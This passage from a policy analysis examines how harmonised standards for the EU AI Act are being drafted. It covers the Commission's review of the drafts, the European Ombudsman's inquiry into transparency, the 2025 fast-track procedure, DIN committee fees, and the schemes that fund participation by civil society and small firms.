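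### The Commission's check and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The defence relies heavily on the fact that a harmonised standard has no legal effect until the European Commission cites it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

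The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Even after a standard has been cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

This is a serious check against a standard that contradicts the Act or omits part of it, but it offers less protection where the Act is vague. The Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements and its developers followed the proper procedure. If the law requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", a strict standard and a fairly lenient one might both pass.

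In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made the process transparent, accountable or balanced enough. It asked for public minutes and the experts' affiliations. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

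In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor but defended the confidentiality. It argued that a draft is not yet law, so the Court's ruling on public access to harmonised standards does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also argued that publishing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The legal distinction is coherent, but it keeps the discussion private while outsiders could still influence the text.

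The reply also showed that the Commission knows little about the experts' employers. The platform's membership list gives no affiliation for each person except the national body that appointed them. In January 2025, the Commission had suggested that people who wanted to see the list could join their national standards body. They could then see which experts Germany had sent, for example, but not how many of them worked for the same company.

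Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

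The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

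Defenders can fairly cite this as an endorsement of the Commission's oversight. It is weaker evidence about the committees, because the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, and CEN, CENELEC and DIN are private organisations.

### Faster drafting in late 2025

By autumn 2025, the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. On 30 September, their technical boards paused new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, the boards agreed to let standards skip the formal vote and asked JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

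CEN-CENELEC described the drafting group's members only as "already-active experts" and did not publish their names or employers. Its announcement set no rule for balancing interests within the group. Other working group members would receive the finished drafts "for information and final comments". Choosing people who already know the text is a sensible way to save time. It also favours organisations that can afford to keep someone active, though ETUC, ANEC and SBS would have had candidates too.

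According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, the fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These include the subjects on which critics most want broad participation. CEN-CENELEC replied that they had consulted the Annex III organisations about the decision and that every draft would still go to a public enquiry. But comments on an approved draft would be held over to the next version, so the enquiry could not fully substitute for a place in the drafting group.

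The measures divided the people working on the standards. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants opposed them. CMS wrote that members of JTC 21 had warned of damage to consensus and "serious unintended consequences", while supporters thought the measures balanced urgency with transparency. ETUC reported in November that the chair had responded to experts' concerns by preparing an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders, but ETUC gave no details of the plan.

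None of these accounts names a German participant. DIN and DKE, the German members of CEN and CENELEC, have seats on the technical boards that made the decision, but neither appears to have published its vote or the joint committee's view of the change.

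## The case for paying to widen participation, and what Germany has tried

Anyone may apply to join the joint committee, but many organisations cannot afford to have someone read drafts and attend meetings for years. The people most concerned about this often accept that committees should write AI standards and that the committees need industry's knowledge. They argue that cost keeps out organisations that the rules allow to join, and that the remedy is to pay for them to take part.

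Paying to widen participation is a modest remedy compared with the ones the critics want. It takes no seats from industry and requires no change in who votes. Its success depends on whether cost keeps people away and whether the money would reach them.

### What a seat costs

For 2026, DIN charges 1,444.50 euros (1,350 euros plus 7% VAT) for each seat on a committee or working group. An organisation needs five seats to follow everything the joint committee does.

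| Body | Meetings in 2025 | Fee for 2026, before VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | 8 | €1,350 |
| Foundational standards and conformity | 11 | €1,350 |
| Data | 8 | €1,350 |
| Trustworthiness | 9 | €1,350 |
| Applications | 7 | €1,350 |
| Total | 43 | €6,750 |

VAT brings the total to 7,222.50 euros, a small expense for a large company but not for a small charity. The 43 meetings are probably the bigger obstacle for the charity. They come to almost one a week, not counting the time needed to read drafts or attend meetings of JTC 21 or SC 42. A company can divide the five seats among five specialists, but a charity with only one person working on AI has to send that person to every meeting or skip some.

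Travel adds little to the cost of taking part, at least for the main committee. It met online seven times in 2025, and people could join its one meeting in Berlin remotely.

Few newcomers would need all five seats. Someone with a single concern, such as human oversight, might need only one working group, which would mean 1,350 euros and seven to eleven meetings a year. But since European projects have no fixed group, a newcomer can't be sure that one group will deal with every relevant AI Act draft.

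Public bodies, professors and the staff of public research institutes pay nothing, because of contracts between the federal government and DIN. DIN's annual report mentions no exemption or discount for consumer groups, other non-profits or small firms. DIN may have separate arrangements for some of them, but a digital rights group going by the published rule would expect to pay as much as a multinational. Because the exemption depends on legal status rather than ability to pay, it covers well-funded public institutes but not five-person start-ups.

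It is hard to tell how much the exemption matters. Universities and research organisations supplied nearly a third of the experts DIN recruited through its AI roadmap, while non-profits supplied only 5%. The gap could mean that the fee deters people, but universities also employ far more AI specialists than non-profits do.

Resources also affect which projects DIN's information technology committee takes on. The committee's most important criterion is market relevance, which business, public authorities and researchers show partly by their willingness to provide the resources a project needs. This criterion matters less for the AI Act standards, because the European Commission requested them, but it makes starting a project harder for groups without money.

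### What keeps people away

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations across the EU that develop or use AI, ranging in size from five staff to about 4,000. Only a small fraction actively took part in standards work or formal consultations. Most of the small and medium-sized providers said they took part rarely or irregularly, mainly because they lacked resources and knowledge of the process. Several thought the process favoured larger corporations.

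The interviews covered JTC 21, its working groups and the national mirror committees together. Kilian and colleagues do not say how many of the 23 organisations were German, so the study can't show how small firms fare on the DIN/DKE joint committee.

The researchers also have a stake in the subject. Kilian is on the board of the German AI Association, an industry group, and runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel also works. Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. *Making digital regulation work*, a post on the OECD's AI website, attributes the study to the association and the institute. These ties may explain why the study's funding proposals concentrate on small firms and start-ups, although it describes civil society and academia as under-represented too. They don't make it less believable that small firms are short of time.

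Some of the firms expected to spend about 100,000 euros a year on staff to comply with the AI Act, and expected founders or managers to spend 10 to 20% of their time on standards. Compared with that, 6,750 euros for five seats is cheap, and a firm might recover the money by learning early what the standards will require. A firm that still stays away most likely has nobody to send or doesn't realise what it would gain.

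Schattner, Holm and colleagues (2024) make the same point about capacity in *Verbesserung der Rahmenbedingungen für deutsche Vertreter in internationalen normgebenden Institutionen*, a motion from the AfD parliamentary group in the Bundestag. They state that small and medium-sized firms often have too little capacity for committee work, or none, but give no source. They cite a Fraunhofer study for the finding that some large companies have the money and staff to take part but see no need to make standards a strategic priority. Money is evidently not enough unless an organisation also thinks the work is worthwhile.

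Civil society groups described similar obstacles at a series of events between April and September 2024. Civic Coding, an initiative of three federal ministries, ran the series with the ZVKI, a centre for trustworthy AI. The concluding paper, Civic Coding's *Was braucht es, um zivilgesellschaftliche Beteiligung an der Normung wirksam zu ermöglichen?* (2024), groups the obstacles under four headings:

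- money to cover staff and other costs through several years of national, European and international work
- staff time, since even keeping track of the drafts takes a lot of it
- expertise in the procedures, technical language and working habits of standards committees, which do too little to help newcomers
- awareness of what standards do and how much influence a single participant can have

These obstacles reinforce one another. For example, many groups don't know that the consensus rule gives even one participant a strong position, so they expect a lot of work for little influence and see no reason to look for money or train anyone. The events are good evidence of how civil society groups see these obstacles, but Civic Coding gives no figures for how many groups face each one.

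Committee work is demanding. In *Entbürokratisierung und Arbeitsschutz* (2026), an issue of its magazine, the occupational safety commission KAN advises experts to read the documents thoroughly, give reasons for every change they want, always propose alternative wording and stay on the committee at least until a project ends. For the AI Act standards, that already means several years, so a one-year grant would have covered only a fraction of the work.

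### The support on offer

Several schemes already help people take part, but the ones that pay are mostly for firms and researchers.

| Scheme | Who can use it | What it offers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPANO | Small and medium-sized firms, research institutions | Money for committee work, patents and the transfer of research into standards | Due to take applications until 2027 |
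| DIN Connect | Start-ups, small and medium-sized firms | Funding | Available in October 2024, now unclear |
| StandICT.eu | Individual European experts | Funding for standards work | Calls for applications in 2024, now unclear |
| DIN Consumer Council's AI expert group | Civil society representatives within the Council's remit | Early access to drafts and a channel for comments, without pay | About 20 members in June 2024, now unclear |
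| Federal funding of DIN's AI work | DIN | Support for AI standardization | Unclear; DIN has asked for it to continue |
| AI inclusiveness newsletter | Anyone | Free information | Running in 2026 |

WIPANO, a federal programme for transferring knowledge through patents and standards, comes closest to paying for committee seats. reflecta's *WIPANO*, a funding directory entry, lists participation in standards committees among the activities the programme supports and gives application deadlines in May and October 2027. DKE says the current funding guideline runs from 2024 to 2027. When Schattner and colleagues wrote their motion, the programme paid up to 10,000 euros towards writing a DIN SPEC. They considered the programme underfunded.

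WIPANO's purpose is commercial. Its guideline in the Bundesanzeiger, the federal gazette, describes standards as a way for companies to open markets for their technologies and help shape the rules for products and interfaces. DKE's template for project proposals requires applicants to describe the benefit to the German economy, the relevance to small firms and the market potential. A group that wanted a stricter clause on discrimination would struggle to fill in that form, even if it found a research institute to apply with.

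DIN Connect has a similar gap, because it is for start-ups and smaller companies.

StandICT.eu, an EU programme, supports individual specialists, so someone from a civil society group could in principle benefit. Kilian and colleagues put its funding at 2.925 million euros over nine calls in two years, an average of 325,000 euros per call for specialists from all over Europe. They consider this too little given what sustained international work costs. They prefer its mentoring scheme, which pairs experienced standardisers with people from start-ups and small firms. But support for one specialist does not give an organisation a permanent post, and the expertise may leave with the person.

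The expert group of the DIN Consumer Council (DIN-Verbraucherrat) is the scheme best suited to civil society. Joining is free, but members are unpaid. When the council called for volunteers in June 2023, it planned regular meetings and webinars on how standardization works. A year later the group had about 20 members, with backgrounds including computer science, applied AI and law, according to Civic Coding's *Der schnelle Einstieg in die Normung* (2024).

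The Council wanted to show these members drafts that the working groups had not yet agreed on. Confidentiality agreements normally prevent outsiders from seeing such drafts. The Council's staff and volunteers then take the group's comments into the committees. Civic Coding reports that these staff and volunteers sit on the joint committee's working groups, including the one on trustworthiness, which the Council's own appeal had not made clear. Early access is more valuable now that comments from the public enquiry usually have to wait for a standard's next version.

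Members of the expert group still have no seat on a committee and only advise the people who negotiate there. They can apply to become one of the Council's committee volunteers, but they need specialist knowledge, enough free time and a credible commitment to consumers' interests. The Council represents private consumers, so the group may not suit an organisation that helps rejected job applicants or people the police have wrongly identified. Civic Coding also warned that useful work in the group takes resources, and that it was not yet clear how civil society would respond.

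Free information reaches more people. KAN recommends the newsletter of JTC 21's inclusiveness group, which is open to everyone. It saves readers some of the work of following the drafts, but they still need someone to send to the meetings. KAN's own support is for occupational safety specialists and includes short online courses in small groups, advice from its office and a three-day seminar advertised for September 2026.

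Federal money for DIN pays for organising standards work rather than for outsiders to join it. In 2025, support from the Federal Ministry of Economics helped DIN's information technology committee set up two new committees, one on resource-efficient software and AI. In its undated lobbying paper *Normen und Standards*, DIN asks the government to keep funding AI standardization and to give companies, particularly small firms and start-ups, more help with standards work. The paper doesn't state how much DIN receives for AI or when the funding ends, and it contains no separate request for civil society.

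Another of DIN's requests is that research funders treat a standard as an achievement equal to a publication or patent, which would help academics. Professors already pay no fee, so career credit might do more to attract them than another grant. DIN also wants spending on standards work to qualify for support as research and development costs. That would mainly help companies, and unless the government limited it to small firms, it would subsidise large ones that can already afford to take part.

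Civic Coding's central complaint is that civil society organisations have no lasting source of money for standards work. Even the Annex III organisations ANEC, ECOS and ETUC rely on temporary support from foundations or partnerships to do this work and staff it, as does the equality network Equinet. Such funding is poorly suited to standards work, which takes years, because a grant can run out shortly before the vote on a standard.

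Some groups hoped that joining European committees as independent organisations would make it easier to raise money. To join, they currently need Annex III status or a formal liaison with the committee, and few can meet the conditions. Civic Coding suggests extending the Annex III list or creating a simpler observer status. It also suggests long-term partnerships with companies, which have the staff and money, though some civil society groups fear losing their independence. Partnerships with academics look less risky, and Equinet has already worked with Karen Yeung.

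Published assessments of these schemes mostly address their design and size. Kilian and colleagues criticise StandICT.eu for its budget but don't measure what the people it funded achieved. Schattner and colleagues wanted the government to consider their proposed changes to WIPANO as part of an evaluation of the programme. A useful evaluation would check whether the people a scheme supports are still on the committee when it votes, and whether any of their wording remains in the text.

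### Who would pay

Kilian and colleagues want both the EU and the federal government to subsidise committee work by small firms and start-ups, but not by large companies. They would base the grants on the actual cost of staff time. This is the right measure if time is the main obstacle, but it is expensive. They also propose appointing experienced members as guides for newcomers, which would cost less and directly address the lack of expertise. It might also reassure committees that inexperienced members would not slow them down further.

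Schattner and colleagues gave the most specific figures, asking for 70 million euros for small and medium-sized firms and 30 million for researchers, officials and representatives of associations, across all fields of standardization. A single grant could be worth up to 300,000 euros over three years. But the money would go mainly towards running committee secretariats, supplying chairpersons and hosting meetings, because the main aim was to strengthen Germany's influence in international standards bodies. A ten-person company that needs someone to read drafts would gain little from a German secretariat. Civil society organisations would benefit only if they counted as associations.

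DIN is in a poor position to pay for wider participation itself. Its income comes mainly from selling standards, other publications and services. DIN reports that its information technology committee could not close a funding gap in 2025, while the institute was changing its funding model, but does not give the size of the gap. Because of the gap, the committee's leadership considered giving up JTC 13, the European cybersecurity committee whose secretariat it runs. DIN took the problem to the Deutsches Strategieforum für Standardisierung, a national forum on standards strategy, and obtained more money as a result.

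DIN's income from selling standards may come under more pressure. Schattner and colleagues argue that the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling, which requires free access to harmonised standards, weakens the finances of standards bodies. Marion Winkenbach, who manages DIN's publishing arm, says in KAN's magazine that there has been no financial damage so far. One reason is that readers can view the free texts on screen but need a paid licence to download or print them. According to the same article, DIN no longer expects to rely mainly on selling standards. Slovenia responded to the change in the law by putting taxpayers' money into its national standards institute.

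Giving civil society organisations twenty free working group seats would cost DIN 27,000 euros a year in lost fees, before VAT. The federal government could cover this by extending to recognised non-profits the contracts that already exempt public bodies and professors. That would remove an arbitrary distinction between a public research institute and a charity, but the charity would still have to pay the salary of the person it sends, which is the larger cost.
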